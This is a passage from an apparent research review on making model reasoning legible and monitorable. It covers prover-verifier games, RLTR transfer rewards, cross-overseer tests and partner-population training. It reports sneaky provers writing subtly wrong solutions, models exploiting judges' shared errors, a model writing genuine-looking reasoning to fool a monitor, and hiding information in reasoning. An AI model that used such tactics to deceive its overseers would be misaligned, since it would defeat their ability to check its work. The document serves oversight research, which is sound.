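Solutions with errors that were harder for the verifier to catch also seemed harder for people to catch. In one example from late in training, the sneaky prover had to work out how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It set up the division correctly but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that mistake. GPT-4's ratings of short passages from many solutions showed the same trend. The worst passage in each solution stayed clearly flawed, but the rest became more sound.

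The human evidence for this is weak because it comes from a pilot with design flaws. Only ten contractors took part, and they had a minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but they judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been getting tired. The main campaign did not include sneaky solutions.

The pilot also leaves unclear what the sneaky prover contributes. In another version of the game, the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, which again trained on its successes and failures. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This might mean that legibility needs the separate roles to carry over to people, but the human judgements came from the same flawed pilot.

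### How small the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured a model's size by the compute used to pretrain it. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. One solution to a problem about the age of a girl's father began with a long series of promises to define useful concepts and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

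When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at mathematics, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. A capable verifier may also follow a solution that skips steps people need. The human judgements for this case also came from the pilot, and the researchers could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings explained the results at either extreme of verifier size.

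They changed the verifier's size but kept the prover the same, so the verifier's ability and the gap between it and the prover changed together. Wang's experiments on judge hacking had the same problem. A developer with a much stronger prover therefore can't tell from these results whether to use a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size or one about as capable as the verifier that worked here.

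All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and all the problems were school mathematics with known answers. The method needs known answers to train the verifier.

### Separating solving from explaining

If the tax arises because one text has to serve two purposes, two models could split the work. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee built a version of it. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work as a proof that a small verifier can check. As before, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid it and argue for a wrong one.

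"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. The translator can replace the solver's reasoning with an entirely different argument, which may be fine for someone checking an answer but would not help a monitor meant to check how the solver reached it.

Kim and Lee used Llama models with 7 billion parameters as solver and translators, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion as verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

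| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee's version of that game kept only about a quarter of the possible gain, compared with about half in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and a different learning algorithm. Kim and Lee also acknowledge another possible main cause of the lost accuracy in both experiments, which is that the prover in the ordinary game has to write its proof without reasoning privately first, whereas the translator can draw on the solver's work.

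The researchers did not test the proofs on people, and one of their examples suggests that they should. The problem asks how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof had become shorter and tidier, but it had lost a step that the reader needed. It calculated 42 and 126, then gave 168 as the total without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and gave 126 as its answer. To a reader who follows only the text, the wrong proof looks at least as consistent as the right one.

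In the formal version of the game, the faithful translator earns reward for making the solver's answers convincing even when they are wrong. In training, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that a more convincing proof of a wrong answer earns less. However, any proof with a below-average verifier score gets the largest penalty, so the translator still gains nothing by making the solver's mistake obvious. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and an overseer would most need help with those.

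### Taking turns with a weaker model

Another approach is to make a weaker model continue the stronger model's text, instead of having a verifier grade it once it is finished. The stronger model then succeeds only if its partner can carry on from what it has written. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), two models wrote each solution together. A coin toss decided which model would continue at each boundary between units of text, such as words or sentences. The weaker model stayed frozen, and the stronger one learned from the solutions that ended in the right answer.

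The stronger model had trained on a set of school problems whose solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. Its partner didn't know this notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of the stronger model's solutions that used the brackets fell from 99% to zero, and its accuracy when working alone stayed above its partner's. The stronger model dropped the brackets without being told to, because using them had made joint solutions more likely to fail.

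The stronger model adapted just as readily to partners that worked in other languages. When its partner answered in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the model learned to answer in that language too, even though its own questions were in English. Its answers suited the partner, but an English speaker would understand less of them. Training with a weaker partner therefore makes text easier for people to understand only to the extent that the partner reads the way they do.

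### Rewarding reasoning that another model can continue

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, hand over only once. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward, or RLTR. The model being trained, called the generator, writes a full solution. The algorithm cuts it off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the opening part to a frozen second model, the receiver. The receiver finishes the problem, and the generator earns a transfer reward of 1 if the receiver gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. The whole reward is

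$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{transfer}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the generator's own answer is right, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards a properly laid-out response. The receiver's success therefore counts ten times as much as the generator's.

The generator and the receiver both succeed only when the answer is right, as in a cooperative game. A judge gives an opinion that the generator could exploit, but the receiver does not. The remaining danger is that the two models develop a private convention, such as a way of abbreviating steps that this receiver happens to complete correctly.

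The main experiment used a Qwen2.5 generator with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 receiver with 3 billion. The researchers compared RLTR with ordinary training on the correctness of answers. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of single solutions and then the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 solutions, in per cent:

| Test | Starting model | Answers only | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 / 82.6 | 76.2 / 82.2 | 77.0 / 84.2 |
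| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.1 / 93.3 | 89.4 / 92.9 | 92.0 / 94.2 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2 / 60.8 | 52.8 / 61.7 | 53.5 / 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8 / 16.7 | 11.6 / 18.9 | 14.8 / 21.1 |

RLTR did better on every measure here, so there was no sign of a legibility tax. On MATH-500 it matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 2.5 times fewer steps, and running the receiver added about 7% to the computation in each step. The two competition sets contain 40 and 30 problems, so some of the differences amount to one or two problems.

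The result did not fully hold for another model family. With a Llama generator and a Llama receiver, RLTR scored higher than ordinary training on MATH-500 by majority vote (63.4% against 59.8%) but lower on average accuracy (45.0% against 50.0%). A user who asks for one solution would therefore have been more likely to get a correct one from the ordinary model.

### Three receivers and a missing test

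Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues also trained the Qwen generator with each of three receivers. The first row shows ordinary training for comparison:

| Receiver used in training | Average accuracy | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 77.0% | 84.2% |

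Both Qwen receivers helped, even the smaller one. The Llama receiver, the only one from another model family, lowered average accuracy and left the final majority vote almost unchanged. The generator may have had to give up patterns that suited its own reasoning, or the Llama receiver may have been worse at mathematics and so given a less useful signal. We can't tell which from a single receiver outside the Qwen family.

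These figures measure how well each generator solves problems, not how well different readers can follow its solutions. To test whether a reader could follow them, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues cut off solutions at various points and counted how often a receiver finished them correctly. RLTR's solutions did best at every length. But the receiver was the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had supplied the reward during training, so the improvement could include habits that suit only that model. They did not report a test with people or with a receiver left out of training. They had trained generators for three receivers, so they could have run a cross-play test by giving each generator's solutions to the other two receivers. As Roytburg and colleagues put it, the method improved capability "without showing effects on legibility".

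The same test is still informative about ordinary training, because the Qwen receiver played no part in the reward there. Late in that training, the receiver became worse at finishing the generator's solutions, even though the generator's own accuracy held steady. This agrees with what Kirchner and colleagues' contractors found, though here the model was newer and the reader was a machine.

### Continuing is not the same as checking

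A receiver can reach the right answer without following the reasoning, for instance by copying an answer stated in the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave models increasingly long portions of another model's solutions to competition problems. When the receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came only after the text had stated the answer, but when they could continue reasoning, as in RLTR, 88.1% came before the text stated it. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of RLTR's success, although nothing in its reward discourages a generator from stating the answer early. On a test of general knowledge, the receivers' results depended much more on what they already knew.

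A receiver that follows the reasoning may still not be good at finding mistakes in it. If the generator makes an error and the receiver corrects it, the generator still earns the transfer reward. RLTR has no sneaky prover and never requires the receiver to reject anything, so it trains for something like completeness without soundness.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model when three listener models that continue its reasoning reach the same answer it did, whether or not that answer is correct. With this reward alone, a Qwen3 model more often stated that a hint in the question had changed its answer, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average. Separate training on correct answers more than made up for the loss. On two tests, most of the increase in these statements disappeared when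 the researchers replaced the three different listeners with three copies of the original model, or with one listener drawn at random.

A model from outside the training, gpt-oss-20b, also rated the reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale, converted to a score out of 100. From a starting average of about 93, training on the listeners' agreement alone raised the score by 1.5 points, and training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1. Both changes are small, but the model that gave the scores had supplied none of the training reward.

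Writing for a listener can also make a model depend more on what it writes. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict which of two pictures people would prefer. Part of its reward depended on how confidently a frozen listener model chose the right picture after reading the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a stock sentence lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 70%. A model trained without the listener did just as well with the stock sentence as with its own reasoning, so that reasoning apparently contributed little to its answers.

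There is a little evidence that people like reasoning that other models can use. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate explanations of medical calculations. Explanations that led different models to the same answer tended to get higher ratings, though the study compared only four sources of explanations and did not test whether the readers could spot errors. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. After one small model was trained on whether its own answers were correct, five other models that read its reasoning agreed with one another in 39% of cases, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

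## Testing legibility with readers the model was not trained for

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues could have run a small cross-play test by swapping their three receivers. The same design works for judges, monitors and verifiers. A developer makes three copies of one model and trains each on rewards from a different overseer, A, B or C. The problems, settings and amount of training stay the same. All three overseers then judge outputs from all three copies and the original model on problems that none of the copies has seen.

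This gives a table with a row for each copy and a column for each overseer. An ordinary check on new questions fills in only one cell. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, reports that a model's reward rose on both training and held-out questions, but the same judge scored both. The paper states that it has no measurements yet from other judges or from people.

### What to measure

Each cell should record how well an overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones, rather than how often it accepts them, because an acceptance rate can rise just because the overseer has become more lenient. This happened with Liu and colleagues' policies, which their own judges scored higher while a stronger judge scored them lower.

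Plain accuracy can mislead too. Suppose training raises the share of a model's solutions that are correct from 60% to 80%. An overseer that accepts everything also rises from 60% to 80% accuracy, though it understands the solutions no better. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct solutions that the overseer accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. An overseer that accepts everything scores 0.5 before and after training, the same as one that guesses.

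Readability ratings are no substitute for testing with other readers. In their information theory paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a checker that wrongly accepted any negative number. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer, and a monitor's accuracy fell sharply. On Emmons and colleagues' scale, another model still rated the final reasoning 3.97 out of 4 for legibility, but only 2.13 for coverage because the text left things out.

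### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. Where a cell has two numbers, they show two possible outcomes of the same experiment.

| Copy | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trained against A | 0.90 | 0.72 or 0.86 | 0.72 or 0.86 |
| Trained against B | 0.72 or 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 or 0.86 |
| Trained against C | 0.72 or 0.86 | 0.72 or 0.86 | 0.90 |

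Write $S_{ij}$ for the balanced accuracy of overseer $j$ on the copy trained against overseer $i$, and $S_{0j}$ for the same overseer's score before training. With $n$ overseers, the average gains are

$$G_{\text{own}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,(S_{ii}-S_{0i}),\qquad G_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(S_{ij}-S_{0j})$$

The general share of the gain is $G_{\text{other}}/G_{\text{own}}$, the other overseers' gain divided by the gain of the copy's own overseer. Each copy's own overseer improves from 0.75 to 0.90, a gain of 0.15. If the other overseers fall from 0.75 to 0.72, none of that gain is general. If they rise to 0.86, they gain 0.11, so about 73% of it is general. A developer who measured only the copy's own overseer would see 0.90 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

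Balanced accuracy also helps to separate a private convention from an error, because a convention raises the training overseer's balanced accuracy, while an error lowers it even though the overseer accepts more outputs.

| What the copy mainly learned | Training overseer's accuracy | Other overseers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer reasoning | Rises | Rises |
| A private convention | Rises | Stays level or falls |
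| One overseer's private error | Falls | Stays about level |
| An error that all the overseers share | Falls | Falls |

Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own answers supplies one real row. Converted to balanced accuracy, the judges' scores before and after the training were:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (supplied the reward) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.55 |
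| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.53 |

All five judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Four of them were larger than the training judge, and two of those four came from other companies. The model had mostly learned to exploit errors that the judges shared. If it had learned a private convention, the training judge's score would have risen.

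### Controls

Overseers differ in ability, so each one's score should be compared with its own score before training. If overseer B still gains nothing from the copy trained against overseer A, B may be too weak to benefit from any explanation. The full table can rule this out if it shows that B gains from the copy trained against B. A test with only one held-out overseer could not rule it out.

Overseers also differ in strictness, so Wang set a separate threshold for each judge. Before training began, every judge accepted 80% of the correct solutions, which gave later changes a common baseline.

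Repeated runs matter because training is partly random. Wang ran each pairing of policy and judge two to four times. In one pairing, two runs took about 90 steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5, one took 51, and one had not reached it after 150. A developer with only one of these runs could have concluded that the judge was easy to fool or hard to fool, depending on the run. The choice of outputs also adds error. With 400 outputs in a cell, half of them right, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall to 0.72 might be due to chance.

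The table needs another row for copies trained only on whether their answers are right. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the monitor's accuracy fell even when the reward did not depend on the monitor, and it fell more steeply when the researchers added a reward for satisfying the monitor. Without the first run, they would have attributed the whole fall to that added reward. In Zhou's control, by contrast, the reward depended on the right answer, and the judge overstated the model's accuracy by almost exactly as much as before training. The increase in overstatement under the judge's reward was therefore due to that reward.

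Training also removes a model's mistakes on easy problems, and the few that remain may be harder to spot. To make mistakes comparable, Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model plant a wrong result in the middle of each sound piece of reasoning and carry it through to the conclusion. They kept the length within 15% of the original and discarded versions that contained giveaway words such as "error". A developer could plant mistakes in every copy's outputs the same way, but should also keep natural mistakes in the test, since planted ones may be easier to find.

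People can judge outputs without supplying any reward, so they add a column to the table but no row. The same is true of any extra models that the developer uses as held-out overseers. Adding a reader takes less work than training another copy, because the reader only judges outputs that already exist. People should see the copies' outputs in random order, without knowing which copy wrote each one. They should judge whether the outputs are right, as the contractors did for Kirchner and colleagues, as well as how clear they seem.

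All of this requires an independent way to know which outputs are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the records of a training run are not enough. The proof compares two worlds in which a model writes the same solutions and a verifier gives them the same rewards. Every accepted solution is right in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Because the model learns from the rewards, training is the same in both worlds and leaves identical records. An alarm that relies only on those records must either sound in both worlds, giving a false alarm in the first, or stay silent in both, missing the errors in the second. A randomized alarm does no better, because it is equally likely to sound in each world.

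The scoring software also needs checking. Wang examined 300 answers that judges had accepted but the software had marked wrong. The software had misread 17 of them, and 12 of those came from a single pairing with the strongest judge.

### Misreading and misjudging

An overseer may score badly because it misread the reasoning, or because it understood the reasoning but judged it badly. Anwar and colleagues call the first problem an information gap and the second an elicitation error, and they prove that the two together set an upper limit on how far a monitor can fall short of an ideal one.

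A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, so self-monitoring can serve as an extra test. If the copy trained against A can read its own reasoning and say when it is about to cheat, while B, an equally able model, cannot, the reasoning probably has a private meaning. If the copy also fails, the more likely explanation is poor judgement or reasoning that leaves too much out. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Stickland and Korbak (2025) in which a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was its own best monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the more common problem for now, because current models are bad at encoding their reasoning.

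### Legibility by default

Most cross-model tests so far have used models not trained for a particular reader. These tests measure default legibility, meaning how well others can follow reasoning that a model learned to write mainly to get right answers.

Default legibility received high readability ratings in 2025. Emmons and colleagues tested five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, rating each model only on problems it had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. The researchers swapped the rating model to check for bias and got similar results, but both raters were versions of Gemini 2.5.

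GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to OpenAI's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so the decline does not seem to come from a private code.

Roytburg and colleagues measured default legibility by what weaker models could do with the text. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Their main measure, transfer utility, uses only problems that all 12 models had solved. They cut each chain of thought at many points and gave the opening part to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which then tried to finish the problem. If $\mu_T(x)$ is the share of problems that the small models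 get right after reading the first $x$ per cent of model $T$'s reasoning, then

$$\mathrm{TU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu_T(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of cutting points. For example, if there were only four cutting points and the small models succeeded 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, transfer utility would be 62.5%. Reasoning that helps early scores higher than reasoning that becomes useful only near the end.

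A model could get a high score by stating its answer in the first line. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar. They also measured how evenly the small models' first successes were spread through the text. A model that puts all the useful content in one place scores badly on this measure.

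More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B was only 58% accurate and ranked second. There were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and ranked first for transfer utility, and Magistral-Small was in the middle for accuracy and ranked last. The correlation calculated from the models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, so the trend is weak. The 12 models also differ in size, maker and training, so the trend does not show that making a model more capable makes its reasoning harder to follow.

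The small models' rankings of whose reasoning was most useful agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 across the three sets of problems. Rankings from OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat stronger reader, had correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 with theirs. Changing the problems affected the rankings more than changing the reader did, with an average correlation of 0.81 between rankings from different sets of problems.

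This agreement gives developers a baseline. Suppose a developer uses RLTR's method to train one of the 12 models with Phi-3-Mini as its receiver. If the model then rises in Phi-3-Mini's ranking but not in Llama's, training has probably fitted it to Phi-3-Mini. If it rises in both, more of the gain is likely to be general.

### Finishing a problem and finding a mistake

Transfer utility doesn't measure how well an overseer rejects bad reasoning, which is the overseer's main task. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked small models to judge whether complete chains of thought were correct. On mathematics with planted mistakes, Phi-3-Mini's warnings were more often justified when the reasoning came from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of justified warnings was 0.90, and it was nearly as high for natural mistakes.

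On the logic puzzles, the monitor raised fewer false alarms when transfer utility was higher, but it did not find more of the planted mistakes. On the science questions, the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Checking the reasoning on science questions requires facts that a small model may not know, however clearly the text is written.

The type of mistake also made a large difference. On a score that combines how many mistakes a reader caught with how many of its warnings were justified, Phi-3-Mini got 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning when the mistakes were planted and 0.47 when they were natural. For Kimi-K2-Thinking the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The natural mistakes came from problems that most of the models had failed, so they were probably harder to judge.

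The results are correlations among 12 models, so they do not show that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor. Roytburg and colleagues also did not test human readers. They found that scores from three existing reward models, which developers use to rate outputs during training, had almost no relation to transfer utility on problems that all 12 models had solved. Training for higher scores from such a reward model would therefore do little to directly make reasoning more useful to weaker readers.

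### Explanations that guide other models

Pal and colleagues tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They gave five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, 100 questions about medical calculations. They replaced each model's reasoning with another's, after a separate model had deleted any statement of the answer. The models agreed 25% of the time with no reasoning to read, and up to 66% when they shared an explanation. The best explanations came from several models writing together. Two models proposed candidate sentences, and a third kept whichever it found least surprising.

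The shared explanations also led models to the same wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning, but 24% of the time with reasoning from the smallest model. OpenThinker-7B improved from 24% to 44% when it read GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The readers evidently followed the reasoning they were given, whether it was good or bad. An overseer led this easily to a wrong answer may be a poor check on the model that wrote the explanation.

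In the study's training experiment, readers of one model's reasoning came to agree more without becoming more accurate. But after a second model, a small Llama, went through reinforcement learning on the same kind of question, the five readers of its reasoning agreed 46% of the time, up from 25%, and their accuracy rose from 25% to 44%.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much one model's reasoning helps a reader predict another model's behaviour. A target model answered a question about a passage. A fixed reader, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the target's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points when Llama was the target. The average gain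 from Llama's reasoning was 18.2 points when other models were the targets.

About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over, which suggests that most of the useful content was about the passage and the rest was specific to Llama. This fraction measures something different from the general share in the overseer table, because Hong and Roth changed the model whose answers the reader had to predict and kept the reader the same. The gap between 24.0 and 18.2 therefore doesn't show whether another reader would understand the reasoning less well.

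They changed the reader only as a check on the Llama results. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the gain from Llama's reasoning was 17.9 points, and step-by-step reasoning was again the most useful kind of explanation. The smaller gain might reflect a difference in understanding, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without an explanation may also have been different. Fluent wording did not account for the benefit of explanations. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence from the passage raised GPT-5-mini's correct predictions by 16.9 points, while a more fluent rewritten explanation raised them by only 1.7.

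### When one overseer supplies the reward

By default, models can use much of what other models write, and small readers largely agree about whose reasoning is most useful. This is probably because they all learned from human text and none of the writers was rewarded for suiting one particular reader. Once a single overseer supplies the reward, training favours whatever that overseer responds to, including habits that no other reader would notice. In the image-guessing game, the fixed listener predicted people's understanding less accurately once it supplied the reward.

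In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this with language models and chains of thought. They gave models tasks with an added nudge, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, and asked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the nudge had influenced the result. During reinforcement learning, a frozen 122-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the answers and read the reasoning. The reward was 4 if the policy followed the nudge and acknowledged this in its reasoning, −2 if it did only one of these, and 0 if it did neither. Three other monitors then read the trained policies' reasoning.

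Scoring these monitors is difficult because a model may give the suggested answer without being influenced by the suggestion. Let $p_1$ be how often the answer appears with the nudge, $p_0$ how often it appears without it, and $d$ the share of those answers with the nudge for which the monitor detects an influence. If $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$, the monitor's true detection rate $r$, for answers that the nudge really caused, must satisfy

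$$\max\left\{0,\frac{d+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r\le \min\left\{1,\frac{d}{R}\right\}$$

Suppose a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 80%, and the monitor detects an influence in 60% of cases. Then $R$ is 0.75, and the true detection rate is somewhere between 47% and 80%. Fu and colleagues multiplied each limit by the share of answers that didn't follow the nudge and that the monitor correctly left alone, which gave an upper and a lower score out of 100. The table shows how many points reinforcement learning added to the upper score and then to the lower one:

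| Policy | Qwen3-32B monitor | Llama 3.3-70B monitor | GPT-OSS-120B monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.8 / 6.8 | 5.0 / 2.9 | 7.9 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 6.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 20.4 / 16.2 | 9.2 / 5.8 | 30.5 / 25.1 |

Every score rose, although none of these monitors had supplied the reward. The monitor from the training judge's family, Qwen, never had the largest gain, so there is no sign that the policies had learned to write in a way that Qwen models understand better than other models do. In one example, a policy had to advertise an app that secretly collected users' data. Before training, the policy wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive people, but its answer promoted the app's privacy. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that the pressure for downloads had led it to promote privacy, and all three monitors recognised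 this influence every time.

The gains were uneven, however. GPT-OSS-120B gained more than three times as much as the Llama monitor from reading the same Mistral outputs, but hardly anything from reading the larger Qwen policy's outputs. Scores on some tasks fell considerably. The judge's instructions asked for open mention of the nudge, which any reader can recognise, so this reward may have left less room for private habits than a general request for convincing reasoning would. It also created an incentive for the policies to follow the nudges more often, including those that encouraged deception.

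Fu and colleagues did not report the training judge's scores on the finished policies, so nobody can calculate what share of the gain was general. They trained each policy once with this method, used no human readers and did not test policies that were trying to evade a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar and colleagues, also leaves fuller tests of transfer between monitors to future work. To get the missing results, Fu and colleagues would need to score the existing outputs with the 122-billion-parameter judge, then train further copies with each of the other monitors supplying the reward.

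## Training with many different partners

Fu and colleagues used a single judge to reward each policy and used other monitors only to test it. Researchers who build cooperative agents often train each agent with many different partners, so that a trick that works with only one of them adds little to the agent's average score. Developers could similarly train a model with many different overseers. So far, the evidence for this approach comes almost entirely from small games in which both players want the same result.

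### Building a population and training against it

In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls one agent and has no say over its teammates. The usual recipe has two stages. The designer first builds a population of $K$ partners, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_K$, and freezes them. The agent then plays many games with partners drawn at random, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to raise its average score across all of them:

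$$\phi^{*}=\arg\max_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi_\phi,\pi_k)$$

As before, $J$ is the average score of a pair. Unlike in self-play, the partners never change, so the agent has to do all the adapting.

Population-based training originally meant tuning many learners in parallel and keeping the best of them. In the two-stage recipe, the designer uses the population only as practice partners for a separate agent, and keeps that agent.

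An average protects an agent only against the mix of partners that went into it, as Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out. Suppose one agent scores 10 with three partners and 2 with a fourth, while another agent scores 7 with all four. Training prefers the uneven agent, because its average is 8. But if most real partners resemble the fourth, the steady agent would be the better choice. Villin and colleagues therefore train the agent on the mix that hurts it most:

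$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{k}\beta_k\,J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the share of games played with partner $k$. The steady agent wins under this rule, because the worst mix for the uneven agent consists entirely of the fourth partner. In their experiments, which included a cooking game, this training produced more robust agents than training with a uniform mix.

### Why more partners may not mean more variety

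The simplest way to build a population is to run self-play several times with different random seeds. *PopGen* reports a test of this in a game where two agents score only if they meet at the same one of four equally good landmarks. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, with four self-play runs each time. On average, the four runs settled on 2.8 different landmarks, and in one repetition all four chose the western one. Four runs that picked landmarks at random would cover about 2.7 on average, so chance alone could explain the overlap. If runs do pick at random, a designer would need about eight of them on average to get a partner for every landmark.

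In Overcooked, the runs shared a bias, so extra seeds would probably not have helped. All 20 self-play policies mostly fetched onions and loaded the pot, and almost none served a soup. Agents trained with these partners hardly ever loaded an onion, because their partners did it for them. When these agents were paired with a partner that only plated and served, the team scored nothing.

Fictitious co-play enlarges the population by keeping earlier checkpoints of each run. Early checkpoints play clumsily and late ones play well, so the agent learns to cope with partners of different skill levels. The version in *PopGen* had 12 partners, from four runs with three checkpoints each. But if all four runs head west, the earlier checkpoints only add partners that head west less reliably.

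Another experiment tested the effect of partner variety separately from the number of partners. The researchers always trained the Overcooked agent with eight partners, but varied how many of them behaved differently and filled the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct behaviours, every trained agent failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, and adding more brought little further improvement.

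A varied population can also be lopsided, with many partners following one convention and few following another. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) groups partners by convention, then picks a convention at random and a partner that follows it. This gives rare conventions as much practice time as common ones. A developer with seven monitors from one model family and one from another would face the same problem, since a plain average over the monitors would give the larger family seven eighths of the weight.

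### Rewarding partners for being different

Some methods reward the partners for behaving differently from one another. Maximum-entropy population training, as *PopGen* describes it, adds a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's average behaviour. Write $\bar\pi$ for the average of the partners' action probabilities. The bonus then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{H}(\pi_k)+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$$

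The sum measures how randomly each partner behaves, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the partners disagree. Only disagreement adds new strategies. Suppose a cook can go left or right. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average behavior is half left and half right. Two partners that each toss a coin have the same average and earn the same bonus, although neither has a strategy. Partners can also differ in ways that don't matter, such as when two cooks take different routes through the kitchen but both carry only onions.

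Other methods look for partners that need different responses. CoMeDi trains partners one at a time. Each new partner, $\pi$, aims to score well with a copy of itself and badly with $\pi_j$, the existing partner that suits it best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,\pi)-0.25\,J(\pi,\pi_j)+J_{\mathrm{mixed}}(\pi,\pi_j)$$

*PopGen* uses a weight of 0.25. Without the last term, the new partner could get a low score with $\pi_j$ by deliberately ruining the game. In mixed play, the new partner starts a game with $\pi_j$, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner replaces $\pi_j$. Only points scored after the replacement count, so the new partner has to keep the game in a state from which it can still do well.

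### Partners that expose a weakness

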